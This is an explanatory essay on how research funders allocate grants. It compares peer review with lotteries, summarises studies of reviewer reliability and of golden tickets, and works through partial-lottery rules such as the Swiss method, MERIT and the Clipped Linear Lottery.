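GrantInq cannot predict how many weak applicants a lottery-first scheme would attract, because the user sets the number of applicants and the quality of their ideas. If weak applicants doubled the size of the pool, a draw of the same size would pick about half as many good applicants. A fixed standard would keep most weak proposals from being funded, but more of the budget would go unspent. The funder could draw more names, but that would require more writing and reviewing.

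The model of review before and after the work raises the related problem of cranks, although it does not rank ideas by quality. A crank is certain of something that nearly everyone else thinks is false, and so has a lot to gain from a rule that ignores reviewers' beliefs. Before the work is done, nothing in the model distinguishes a crank from a researcher like zur Hausen. The model also covers only one project at a time, so it does not show whether people who are repeatedly wrong would eventually lose support.

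A funder can discourage opportunists by limiting their access to future funding. The European Research Council bars some applicants whom it rejects at an early stage from reapplying for two years. Carnehl and colleagues also describe a model by Maurer and Scotchmer in which the funder supports every first-time applicant but gives further grants only to those who did the work, so an opportunist gets only one grant. In the model, the funder can see whether a researcher did the work, but real funders mostly see whether the project succeeded. A funder that cut off everyone whose project failed would also punish researchers who took a worthwhile risk and were unlucky.

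## How well do reviewers' scores predict which projects succeed?

Drawing lots throws away whatever information reviewers' scores contain, so a lottery costs a funder little if they contain little. A simple formula gives the size of the loss. If scores follow a bell curve and average results rise in a straight line with scores, funding the top scorers instead of drawing lots improves the average result by:

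*r* × *i* standard deviations

Here *r* is the correlation between scores and results, and *i* is how far the winners' average score lies above the average for all applicants, in standard deviations. If a fifth of applicants win, *i* is about 1.4. The gain per grant would then be 0.56 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.4, but only 0.14 with a correlation of 0.1.

The correlation *r* between scores and project success depends partly on reliability, which is how similar the scores would be if different reviewers had been chosen. Luck in the choice of reviewers is unrelated to a project's success, so *r* cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. Reliable scores may still predict badly, because reviewers can share a mistake, such as the penalty for very novel proposals that Boudreau and colleagues estimated.

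### Would other reviewers choose the same projects?

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, studied the scores that 45 Australian panels of seven to 13 members gave to 2,705 medical research proposals in 2009. Of these proposals, 620 won funding. To imitate slightly different panels, Graves and colleagues repeatedly drew at random from the scores each proposal had received, so that some members counted twice and others not at all, and ranked the proposals again each time. Of the 620 winners, 59% would have lost their grant in at least one redraw. Among all proposals, 9% always won, 29% sometimes won and 61% never did.

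The 59% includes any winner that lost in even one redraw, so it does not mean a new panel would replace 59% of the winners. But the redraws reuse scores from people who sat in the same room and heard the same two spokespeople introduce each proposal. Graves and colleagues expected two independent panels to differ more than their redraws did.

Comparisons of separate panels support that expectation. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the NIH's review process and found that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. The team's slides, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within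 panels rose to 0.67, but different panels agreed with each other no more than chance would produce (−0.05).

However, Pier and colleagues used 25 applications that had all won NIH funding. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals, so it falls when proposals are similar in quality, even if reviewers are just as careful. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues found the same effect in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026) at a Norwegian funder, the Foundation Dam. Its reviewers disagreed less than those at three other funders, but its scores were the least reliable because they covered a narrow range. Pier and colleagues' result therefore shows how hard it is to choose among strong proposals, but is much weaker evidence about how well reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones.

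Hesselberg and colleagues had 134,991 reviews from the four funders, covering rejected proposals as well as successful ones. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging reviews cancels out some of the luck. If one review has reliability *ρ*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability:

*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With the three to five reviews per proposal that these funders typically used, reliability rose to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability, would take eight to 14 reviewers. But even with a reliability of 0.50, scores could correlate with project results at up to 0.71, so these figures alone do not show that a lottery would choose projects almost as well.

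The findings on reviewer disagreement do not suggest an easy way to improve review. Most disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular proposals. Adjusting for differences in how strict reviewers are would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Specialists disagreed with one another about 15% more than other reviewers did, perhaps because they notice more points on which experts can reasonably differ.

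Reviewers seem to agree more often on what to reject than on what to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal was fundable for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap arises because the range of fundable scores, 1.0 to 1.9, was narrower than the range for the rest, 2.0 to 5.0. Still, the pattern matches the Australian result that most losing proposals lost in every redraw.

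In a trial at the Volkswagen Foundation, two selection processes chose mostly different projects from the same 140 proposals. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Applicants as reviewers*, compared a conventional panel with a process in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals. The panel picked 11 and the applicants picked ten, with three in common. Two random draws of those sizes would share 0.8 on average, so the agreement was better than chance, but not by much. When Butters and colleagues redrew the applicants' reviews, an average of 5.5 of the ten winners kept their places, even though each proposal had about ten reviews. The processes differed in more than their reviewers, because foundation staff had removed about half the proposals before the panel saw them.

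It is also unclear how much a score reflects the project. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) reports an experiment in a Dutch competition for early-career grants of €800,000. Half the panellists got each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the other half got the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Leaving out the full proposal made no detectable difference to the rankings. Avin's simulated reviewers judge only the project, whereas these panellists may have relied mainly on the applicant's record.

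### Do better scores lead to better results?

Studies comparing scores with later publications and citations have produced conflicting results. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents a study by Li and Agha of about 130,000 funded NIH applications, in which better scores were associated with more publications and citations. In 2016, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reported that NIH scores distinguished poorly between more and less productive grants.

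Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, summarises several studies. Lauer and colleagues followed 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants over thirty years. A grant that led to a paper in the top tenth for citations had a better score than one that did not about 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Gallo and colleagues found a moderate correlation between scores and citations for 227 biology projects, though with wide variation. In a systematic review of 105 studies, Guthrie and colleagues concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor of later performance.

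Nearly all this evidence comes from funded projects, because researchers can seldom trace what became of rejected proposals. This makes scores look less informative than they are. Suppose scores and results correlate at 0.4 across all applicants, both follow bell curves, and the funder supports the top fifth. Among the funded projects alone, the correlation would be only about 0.2, because their scores are all fairly similar. The 227 biology projects were about 11% of 2,063 applications, so the correlation may have dropped even more there.

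The relevant correlation depends on which proposals would enter the lottery. If a lottery replaced review altogether, the funder would lose the predictive value measured by the larger correlation, since reviewers could no longer keep out the weakest proposals. The loss would be closer to that measured by the smaller correlation if the lottery included only proposals near the funding line.

In 2009 an economic stimulus law let the NIH fund 165 heart, lung and blood grants that would normally have just missed the funding cutoff. Wang reports that Danthi and colleagues compared these with 458 grants that had met the usual standard and found no clear difference in citations per dollar. This suggests that the cutoff was not separating good projects from bad ones. But the extra grants were smaller and shorter, and small grants often do well per dollar whatever their scores, so the comparison probably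 makes the extra grants look better than they were.

### Can one supporter see what a panel misses?

Wang avoids the problem of missing data on rejected work by studying a machine-learning conference that publishes the reviews of papers it rejects. Wang wanted to test the reasoning behind "golden tickets", which let one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Supporters argue that averaging scores favours proposals nobody objects to over those that one reviewer believes in. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given its reviewers golden tickets since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation proposes trials in its 2027 budget request.

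The study covers 10,625 papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, when it used an unusual scoring scale. Each paper typically had three to five reviews. Wang asked which rejected papers would have received the most citations if the conference had accepted a few more, and compared four ways of choosing them against a lottery. Wang measured success by a paper's citation percentile, its rank by citations after two years among all that year's submissions.

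Three invented papers show how the rules differ. Paper A has scores of 6, 6 and 6, paper B has 8, 4 and 4, and paper C has 7, 7 and 1. The last column gives Wang's results when the number of extra places is 10% of the number of accepted papers.

| Rule | Papers it favours | Choice | Gain over a lottery, in percentiles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | Highest average score | A | 6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) |
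| Highest score | Best single review | B | 5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) |
| Disagreement | Widest spread of scores | C | 1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| Lone support | Largest gap between the best and second-best scores, adjusted for the panel mean and number of reviewers | B | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) |

The panel mean beat lone support by 7.75 percentiles (interval 4.35 to 11.09). Lone support did no better than a lottery, and at this budget Wang could rule out an average difference between the two of more than five percentiles in either direction.

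Choosing by the highest score worked well only because papers with one high score tend to have high averages too. Once Wang adjusted for the average, the advantage disappeared. A further test compared pairs of papers with the same average score, year and number of reviewers, in which only one paper had a reviewer who thought it good enough to accept. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the difference in citations was 0.17 percentiles, which is indistinguishable from zero.

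These results count against golden tickets, which make sense only if an enthusiastic reviewer knows something that the average score leaves out. If a reviewer's enthusiasm predicts nothing beyond the average score, a funder with money for ten more projects should fund the next ten on its list. An enthusiastic minority is also common. In the Swiss data Wang cites, 22% of unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line.

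The same results count against drawing lots among all rejected proposals, because the average score had some predictive value even low in the ranking. The gain of 6.6 percentiles is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The extra places went to roughly the top 6.5% of rejects, for which *i* is about 1.95, so the formula at the start of this section implies a correlation of only about 0.13. Funders that use lotteries usually draw only among proposals that have passed a quality check, and scores would probably predict even less within that group.

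Real golden tickets might still do better than Wang's imitation of them. A reviewer with only one vote must choose one proposal, and may use knowledge that the scores don't reflect. At ARPA-E, an American energy research agency, programme directors choose projects without needing a panel's approval. Wang reports that Goldstein and Kearney found the directors favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, without a significant loss in short-term performance. This is some evidence that people can use disagreement well, although the study did not compare the directors' choices with what a lottery or the average score would have picked.

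Conference reviewers also see finished work, while a grant panel has to guess what the work will find. This probably made the panel mean a better predictor here, and scores for proposals may predict less well. Another weakness is that Wang could find citation records for only 70% of the rejected papers. The pattern held under plausible assumptions about the missing papers, but the conclusion would fail if they include most of the papers that lone supporters were right about.

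The choice of citations as the measure of success matters most for exploratory projects. A paper that opens an unfamiliar topic may have few readers after two years because few people work on it yet. Reviewers and citing authors also come from the same community, so a shared taste for familiar topics would raise both scores and citations and make review look more predictive than it is. An average of percentiles also hides rare successes. The most-cited paper of the year gets the same percentile whether it has slightly more citations than the next one or has founded a new field. The argument for golden tickets, like Gillies's argument for lotteries, is mainly about these rare successes. Wang accepts that a rule with no advantage on average could still have an advantage among the most exceptional papers.

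### Why would the best policy fund only five people?

If panels rely heavily on applicants' records, a funder could skip the panel and use the records directly. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, tested how well this might work using data on about 4,400 researchers at 20 institutions. They scored each researcher over a five-year period by averaging three percentile ranks among colleagues at the same institute: number of papers, citations per paper, and citations to the most-cited paper. Researchers with high scores tended to score well again in the next five years, although the number of papers was much steadier than the citation measures.

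Sorzano and Pueche-Granados then searched for the best way to divide a budget among these people, using the past scores to choose and the later scores to judge the choice. The value of a policy was:

*U* = *b*₁*s*₁ + *b*₂*s*₂ + … + *b_N s_N*

Each *b* is a researcher's share of the budget, and each *s* is that researcher's later score, from 0 to 1. The best lottery in the search funded only five of the 4,400 researchers. The best rule without a lottery put no money into exploration and concentrated funding as heavily as the search allowed.

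They attribute the result to partly predictable careers and "heavy-tailed" impact, meaning that a few papers receive an enormous share of citations. But the scores are percentiles, which cannot exceed 1 however famous a paper becomes, so heavy tails add nothing to *U*. The formula is enough to explain the result, because moving 1% of the budget from one researcher to another changes *U* by 0.01 times the difference between their later scores. If past scores predict later ones at all, moving money towards the researchers with the highest past scores raises *U* on average, however concentrated the funding already is.

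Two features of real research would set a limit. The first is diminishing returns. In the formula, a researcher's later score stays the same however much money they receive, so someone given a fifth of the budget counts for a fifth of *U* even if they write no extra papers. The studies that Aagaard and colleagues reviewed mostly found that extra money buys less and less beyond some point.

Funding rounds also affect one another. Suppose researcher A reliably scores 0.8, while there is a 40% chance that newcomer B would score 1.0 every round and a 60% chance that B would score 0.4 every round. The funder can support only one of them per round and must fund B once to learn B's score.

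1. In a single round, A yields 0.8 and B yields 0.64 on average, so the funder should choose A.
2. Trying B first costs 0.16 in that round. In each later round the funder can keep whichever is better, which yields 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88 on average, a gain of 0.08 a round.
3. The trial therefore pays for itself after three rounds and comes out ahead from the fourth.

Rounds also affect one another when topics run out. In the earlier example, choosing by merit alone fell behind after the funder had used up the topics on the known hill.

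Sorzano and Pueche-Granados judge each policy on a single five-year period, so the funder can never apply what it learns from its grants, and no topic runs out. Learning for later decisions and topics running out are the two reasons to explore in Avin's and Sakamoto's models. Exploration therefore could not have performed best under this objective, whatever the data had shown. The data also exclude researchers with fewer than two papers in the first period, including many of the newcomers a funder might want to try.

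Sorzano and Pueche-Granados recognise that their objective favours concentrating the money, so they add a reward for spreading it and recommend the lottery that results, which is weighted by past performance. They say the case for spreading money rests mostly on other goals, such as diversity, fairness and renewal. But both examples suggest that even a funder that cares only about results should explore if it expects to fund several more rounds. Their evidence that track records predict later performance is still useful, but it concerns people rather than projects and does not show whether reviewers could improve the predictions.

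### Could AI agents test the alternatives?

No funder has tried all these rules side by side and followed the rejected projects for decades. It is easier to simulate them. *Designing grant-review panels for better funding decisions*, by Feliciani, Morreau and colleagues, uses a simulation based on a national funding agency's procedures to test how grading affects a panel's choices. In a conventional simulation like this, the modeller has to decide in advance how reviewers behave.

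In *Silicon Reviewers* (2026), Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj proposed using AI agents instead. They would train the agents on past evaluations until they behaved like a real panel, check them against real decisions, and then use them to try out golden tickets, partial lotteries or panels with different members. They plan the check against real decisions but report no results from it. The 85% accuracy they mention comes from other work, in which AI imitated the behaviour of individual people. They acknowledge that their agents may not reproduce how a group discusses proposals, and the NIH experiment suggests that discussion can make two panels disagree more.

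It would be hard to check agents that imitate a review panel by comparing their decisions with the real panel's. Renganathan and colleagues estimate that a quarter of funding decisions would reverse with different reviewers. If so, even a perfect imitation would match only about three-quarters of the real decisions, just as a second human panel would. At a funder that rejects 80% of proposals, a program that rejected everything would match 80% of decisions. A better test would be whether the agents reproduce the whole pattern of disagreement, including which kinds of proposal divide a panel. Even then, they would only predict what reviewers would choose. To learn whether a golden ticket or a lottery leads to better science, the funder would need to know how the projects turned out, including those the real panel rejected.

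Early experiments with AI reviewers have addressed narrower questions. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) weakened features such as the budget, timeline or clarity of six British engineering and physical science proposals, then tested whether AI reviewers noticed. Reviewing a proposal section by section worked better than reading it in one pass or using a "council" of AI characters that imitated an expert panel. Noticing such flaws is useful for screening, but it is a different skill from predicting which sound proposal will lead to a discovery.

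*Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates a whole research system in which AI agents choose topics, write papers, review them and compete for grants. The behaviour that matters most for the comparison with lotteries is how strongly funders penalise unconventional proposals. The program has a setting for this, but it was zero in the reported experiments.

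## How should chance and judgement be combined?

Reviewers' scores give some indication of which projects will succeed, but not enough to rank similar proposals reliably. A funder could therefore let reviewers decide the clear cases and draw lots for the others. *Focal randomisation* (Brezis, 2007) proposed an early version of this because expert committees are conservative and too often reject new ideas. In this scheme, the panel funds the proposals it finds most promising, rejects those it does not recommend and draws lots for those in between (Feliciani, Luo and Shankar, *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, 2024).

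### Where does the draw fall?

Lotteries differ in which proposals enter the draw. Feliciani and colleagues sort selection rules into five types, from no chance to nothing but chance:

| Type | Who enters the draw | Funders that have used it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Peer review | Nobody | Most funders |
| 1. Tie-breaking lottery | Proposals that tie at the funding line | Swiss National Science Foundation, Research Council of Norway |
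| 2. Lottery with bypass | Fundable proposals, except the best, which win grants directly | Volkswagen Foundation, Austrian Science Fund, Novo Nordisk Foundation |
| 3. Lottery of fundable proposals | Everything above a quality threshold | Health Research Council of New Zealand, British Academy |
| 4. Full lottery | Every eligible proposal | None |

Two designs from earlier sections do not fit any single row. A lottery-first scheme is a full lottery followed by ordinary peer review, and Avin's triage draws half the grants from unfamiliar proposals. The taxonomy extends an earlier one by the philosopher Jamie Shaw, which also classifies designs by how finely reviewers rank proposals and whether everyone in the draw has the same chance. Every real lottery that Feliciani and colleagues could find gave everyone in the draw the same chance.

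They also simulated the five types, usually with 100 proposals and a panel whose scores contained random errors and a bias towards some applicants. Tie-breaking lotteries selected proposals nearly as well as peer review and were nearly as biased. Lotteries with bypass performed much like peer review when the draw decided 10% of the grants, and much like a full lottery when it decided 90%. Several funders use this type, but Feliciani and colleagues found no published reasoning about how to set that share.

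More chance always made choices less accurate in this simulation, because a choice counted as correct if the same panel would have made it with unlimited time and knowledge. Under that definition, a panel's only possible mistakes are random errors and bias, so the simulation cannot show a lottery finding a good project that the panel would undervalue even under ideal conditions. The simulation is useful for comparing fairness, but it does not test whether lotteries help exploration.

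### Which proposals are too close to call?

The Swiss National Science Foundation has a broad idea of a tie. Under the method that Heyard, Ott and colleagues describe in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021), two proposals need not have the same score to enter the draw together. The method has five steps:

1. A statistical model treats each score as the sum of the overall average, the proposal's quality, the reviewer's tendency to score high or low, and random error.
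2. The model is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a rough assumption about how much quality varies and updates it using the scores. The result is a range of plausible qualities for each proposal, with a probability for each value.
3. These probabilities give each proposal an expected rank, which is 1 plus the probability that each other proposal is better, added up over all of them.
4. The provisional funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal that the budget covers.
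5. Each proposal also has a 50% interval, a range of ranks that has about an even chance of containing its true rank. The funder supports proposals whose interval is entirely better than the line, rejects those whose interval is entirely worse and draws lots among the rest.

Suppose five proposals compete for two grants, and the model's uncertainty about each proposal's quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. The gap in quality between any two proposals then has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. These figures are invented, but the ranks and intervals are calculated from them.

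| Proposal | Estimated quality (1 to 6) | Expected rank | 50% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.4 | 1.21 | 1 | Fund |
| B | 4.8 | 2.51 | 2 to 3 | Draw |
| C | 4.6 | 3.04 | 2 to 4 | Draw |
| D | 4.5 | 3.31 | 3 to 4 | Reject |
| E | 3.6 | 4.93 | 5 | Reject |

B's expected rank is 2.51, which is one plus the probabilities that A, C, D and E are better than B (0.885, 0.345, 0.274 and 0.008). B is the second-best proposal and the budget covers two, so the funding line is also at 2.51. A receives a grant outright, and B and C each have an even chance of receiving the other grant.

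D is only a tenth of a point behind C but has no chance of being funded. With a 90% interval, D would join the draw. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% interval a "political choice", which the foundation made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial.

The draws are small. Heyard and colleagues applied the method to five panels from a 2020 fellowship competition. The medicine panel and the science and engineering panel would each have held a draw among four proposals for two fellowships. The other three panels would have needed no draw, so chance would have decided four of the 32 fellowships. For a larger competition with 353 project proposals, figures in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* imply that about 13 proposals would have entered a draw for the last seven of 106 grants.

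The statistical model itself improves the ranking a little. In simulated panels with 50 proposals and ten reviewers, Heyard and colleagues found that the simplest version of their model had a typical error of about 1.9 places, compared with about 2.1 for ranking by average score. But the intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the scores. If a whole panel marks down an unusual proposal, its interval may be narrow and still miss the rank the proposal deserves.

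### Preparing for the worst case

A funder that fully trusts such a model doesn't need a draw. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* proves this for any goal that depends only on the ranking and the true quality of the proposals. The expected result of a draw is an average over the possible selections, and an average can't be better than the best of them. In the five-proposal example, funding A and B would support an average of 1.52 of the two truly best proposals, while drawing between B and C lowers this to 1.39. The proof does not cover other reasons for a lottery, such as saving panel time, reducing applicants' effort or learning about neglected topics.

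The paper's own method, MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k), is for funders that do not trust the probabilities. It uses only the intervals, which can come from any source, such as the lowest and highest score each proposal received. If two intervals overlap, either proposal might be better. If one is entirely above the other, the funder treats that proposal as definitely better. MERIT then chooses the chances *p* that maximise:

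the smallest possible value of (*p₁* + *p₂* + … + *p_k*)

Here *k* is the number of grants, and the sum covers the *k* truly best proposals. It takes its smallest value when the true ranking is the least favourable one that the intervals allow, given the odds the funder has set.

In the example, the intervals put A first and E last but allow B, C or D to be second. MERIT therefore funds A and gives B, C and D each a one-in-three chance.

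| Rule | Chances for A, B, C, D, E | Best two funded on average, if the Swiss model is right | Worst case, if the intervals are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top two | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.52 | 1 |
| Swiss rule | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1.39 | 1 |
| MERIT | 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1.31 | 1.33 |

The Swiss rule is based on whether a proposal's interval crosses the funding line, while MERIT is based on which proposals could belong among the winners. D's interval misses the line but overlaps those of B and C, so only MERIT gives D a chance of funding. MERIT's guarantee depends on the intervals being accurate. Its worst case looks better than its average because the guarantee treats the intervals as certain, whereas the Swiss model leaves a 3% chance that A is not among the best two.

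MERIT also never funds a proposal while rejecting another whose interval lies entirely above the first one's. A lottery among all proposals above a threshold can produce this outcome, because a clearly better proposal may lose the draw to a clearly worse one.

A real competition has an enormous number of possible sets of winners, but the program checks only *k* + 1 candidates for the worst case each time it adjusts the odds. It handled more than 11,000 papers in under five minutes on a laptop. On data from the Swiss foundation and two machine-learning conferences, MERIT's worst case included up to 19 percentage points more of the best proposals than the Swiss rule's. The two methods did about equally well on average when the Swiss model was correct. But in the Swiss competition with 353 proposals, they entered almost the same number of proposals in the draw, so the choice between them would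 have made little difference to that funder.

Under both rules, a bigger budget can reduce an applicant's chances. With one grant, two overlapping front-runners might each have an even chance. If the funder adds a second grant, one of them may become certain to win, while the other competes with two lower-ranked proposals and has only a one in three chance. In the Swiss data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances under the Swiss rule from 75% to 52%. No rule can always avoid this and also have the best possible worst case.

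### Changing the odds gradually

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, who also devised MERIT, object in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) that such rules respond too abruptly to scores. In their example, eight proposals compete for two awards. Proposal 8 wins outright, and proposals 6 and 7 each have an even chance of the other award. If one reviewer gives proposal 5 one more point, it joins the draw and its chance rises from zero to one in three. Proposals 6 and 7 also fall to one in three, a loss of 17 percentage points each, although their scores have not changed.

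When Goldberg and colleagues changed single reviews in the conference data by one point, some papers' chances of selection moved by more than 30 percentage points under both MERIT and the Swiss rule. Ordinary ranking can be even more abrupt, since one point can take a proposal from certain rejection to certain funding. Supporters of lotteries want small differences in scores to matter less, but these rules partly move the problem from the funding line to the boundary of the draw.

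Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, increases a proposal's chance in a straight line with its score *u*:

*p* = *wu* + *b*, cut off at 0 and 1

The slope *w* sets how much a candidate's chance changes with their score, and the program chooses *b* so that the chances add up to the number of grants. Suppose four candidates with scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 compete for two grants. If *w* is 2 and *b* is −0.6, their chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If the second candidate's score then rises to 0.5, *b* falls to −0.7 to keep the total at two grants. The two middle chances shift only slightly, to 0.3 and 0.7, and the other two stay the same.

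A funder can set a limit *L* on how sensitive the odds are. If one review changes by some amount, the chances of all proposals together change by at most *L* times that amount. For *n* proposals with *r* reviews each, scored from 0 to 1 and averaged, the total score of the winners falls short of the top *k* by no more than:

*k*(1 − *k*/*n*) / (2*Lr*)

With 20 grants, 100 proposals, five reviews per proposal and *L* = 1, the loss is at most 1.6 points, compared with up to 16 for an equal draw among all 100. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no rule with the same limit can have a much smaller worst-case loss. However, the loss is measured in reviewers' scores, so it doesn't show how much science the funder gives up.

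The Clipped Linear Lottery can fund a proposal scored 0.4 and reject one scored 0.7, which MERIT would forbid if their intervals did not overlap. MERIT makes sense if the funder trusts only the order of clearly separated proposals. The Clipped Linear Lottery also needs the size of the gaps between scores to be meaningful, so that a gap of 0.2 deserves twice the difference in the chance of funding that a gap of 0.1 does.

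The lottery that Sorzano and Pueche-Granados recommend gives everyone at least some chance. They would score researchers by past performance and make the chance of selection proportional to an exponential of the score *s*. Combining their two settings into a single "temperature" *T*, the chance that researcher *i* wins a given draw is:

*p_i* = exp(*s_i*/*T*) / (exp(*s₁*/*T*) + … + exp(*s_N*/*T*))

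At a very high temperature, every *s*/*T* is close to zero and every exponential is close to 1, so each of the *N* researchers has a chance close to 1/*N*. As the temperature falls towards zero, the ratio between the chances of two researchers, exp((*s_i* − *s_j*)/*T*), grows without limit whenever *i* has the higher score. The top scorer then wins almost every time, or the top scorers share the odds if they are tied. Three researchers show both limits:

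| Score | *T* = 10 | *T* = 0.2 | *T* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34% | 69% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 6% | 0% |

To award several grants, the funder removes each winner and draws again. The formula comes from maximising the average score of the winners minus a penalty for departing from equal odds, so the temperature reflects how much the funder values spreading its money, not how much exploration a field needs. Goldberg and colleagues found that, at the same sensitivity, the exponential lottery chose lower-scoring winners than their own lottery did, partly because even the weakest candidates keep a chance. A funder that doubts its low scores might see that chance as an advantage.

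### Does the draw reach unfamiliar work?

Most of these designs randomise among proposals that reviewers understand and rate well, but Avin's result concerns proposals that reviewers cannot judge, and triage draws only from those. In the earlier example with two grants and ten candidates, drawing both winners from the four projects that reviewers could see would yield 8 units on average, while choosing the best two of those four would yield 13. Neither method would fund the two best projects overall, because reviewers could not see them.

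Avin's result therefore does not directly support tie-breaking lotteries, the Swiss rule, MERIT or the Clipped Linear Lottery. Nor does it directly support focal randomisation if the panel puts the new ideas that Brezis wanted to protect in its bottom group. These rules may have other benefits. Heyard and colleagues expect shorter discussions of borderline cases, for instance, and in Gross and Bergstrom's contest model a large draw saves applicants effort.

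The word "triage" may add to the confusion. Roumbanis (2023), in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, uses it for a different rule from Avin's, a lottery of fundable proposals in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and a draw picks from the rest.

Unfamiliar proposals could still enter the newer kinds of draw if reviewers disagreed about them, because disagreement tends to widen the intervals. But Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones. If reviewers agree on a low score, a method based on disagreement will treat the proposal as clearly weak.

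As a partial remedy, *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* suggests widening intervals using experiments on reviewers' prejudices. If E in the five-proposal example were highly novel, the funder might extend E's interval to ranks 2 to 5. MERIT would then give B, C, D and E a one in four chance each. It is hard to decide how far to extend the interval, because Boudreau and colleagues' estimates of the penalty for novelty varied widely.

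A funder could also ask reviewers whether they feel able to judge a proposal, separately from how good they think it is, and reserve some grants for a draw among the proposals they feel unable to judge. That would be close to triage. Restricting who may apply would also bring a lottery closer to triage. Heyard and colleagues note that lotteries in New Zealand, at the Volkswagen Foundation and in Austria focused on transformative or unconventional ideas. Most proposals in such a programme should be unfamiliar, although reviewers still decide which ones are good enough for the draw.

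### Should reviewers screen out weak proposals?

Roumbanis would remove reviewers altogether. A partial lottery still requires everyone to write a proposal, and Roumbanis cites an estimate that Swedish researchers spend 10% to 20% of their research time doing so. A partial lottery also leaves reviewers in charge at the stage where unusual ideas may be most at risk. Roumbanis discusses a study of the European Research Council in which risky proposals did worse, and one explanation was that panel members read only a short summary and a CV in the first round.

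The alternative that Roumbanis sketches for a country like Sweden has two parts:

- Universities would receive 60% to 70% of government research money directly, up from about 45%, and would guarantee every researcher some time for research.
- A pure lottery would distribute the rest among less established researchers. Nobody would write a proposal. A simple program would check facts such as whether a person has a doctorate, and winners would have to sit out the next two or three years.

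Roumbanis's main example is Katalin Karikó, whose work on messenger RNA later made new vaccines possible. By the mid-1990s she had submitted more than 20 grant proposals without success, and her university removed her from her faculty position. After she published her most important results in 2005, NIH reviewers ranked another of her proposals in the bottom half, so the panel never discussed it. A lottery limited to proposals near the funding line would not have helped her. Twenty draws with a 15% chance each, the success rate Roumbanis gives for the Swedish Research Council, would have given her a 96% chance of at least one grant.

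But like Gillies's example of zur Hausen, this case was chosen in hindsight, and a lottery would have given the same odds to everyone else in the bottom half. Roumbanis's plan would also still depend on expert judgement, because it relies on universities to hire well. A bias against unusual researchers could therefore affect them earlier in their careers. Roumbanis accepts that the plan puts more responsibility on hiring committees and thinks universities can monitor them.

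Shaw's proposal, as Roumbanis describes it, is narrower. It would use a "nonpartial lottery", in which no panel ranks or thins out the proposals, for what Shaw calls "luxury science", research with no firm deadline. Shaw argues that screening makes sense only if reviewers can predict which projects will fail. Reviewers often agree about weak proposals, but they can agree and still be wrong. If their predictions are useful for about five years and worthless after that, they should screen urgent work but not research that may take decades to show its value. Roumbanis doubts that anyone could separate urgent science from luxury science, and objects that most researchers would still have to write proposals.

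Reviewers may also reject a proposal for reasons other than a prediction about its success. They may notice that an experiment cannot answer the question it is meant to address or that a calculation is wrong, and such flaws matter however long the project takes. Wang's results for rejected conference papers also give screening some support, at least over the short term.

Leaving aside its cost, screening proposals before a lottery helps if those it removes are worth less on average than those it keeps. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and 20 grants, and reviewers would remove 30 proposals. The 70 they keep are worth one unit each, so a draw among those yields 20 units. Of the 30 they remove, 29 are worthless and one is a breakthrough worth *B* units. A draw among all 100 yields 14 + *B*/5 units on average, which is more than 20 only if *B* is above 30. Screening is therefore better unless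 reviewers reject very valuable projects or often reject good ones.

Nobody knows the average value of the proposals that real panels reject, because funders seldom support any of them. A funder could find out by awarding some grants by lottery among rejected proposals and comparing the results with those of the projects its panel chose. It would have to wait long enough for slow projects to succeed and fund enough rejected proposals to have a good chance of including a rare breakthrough.

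## What have real funding lotteries shown?

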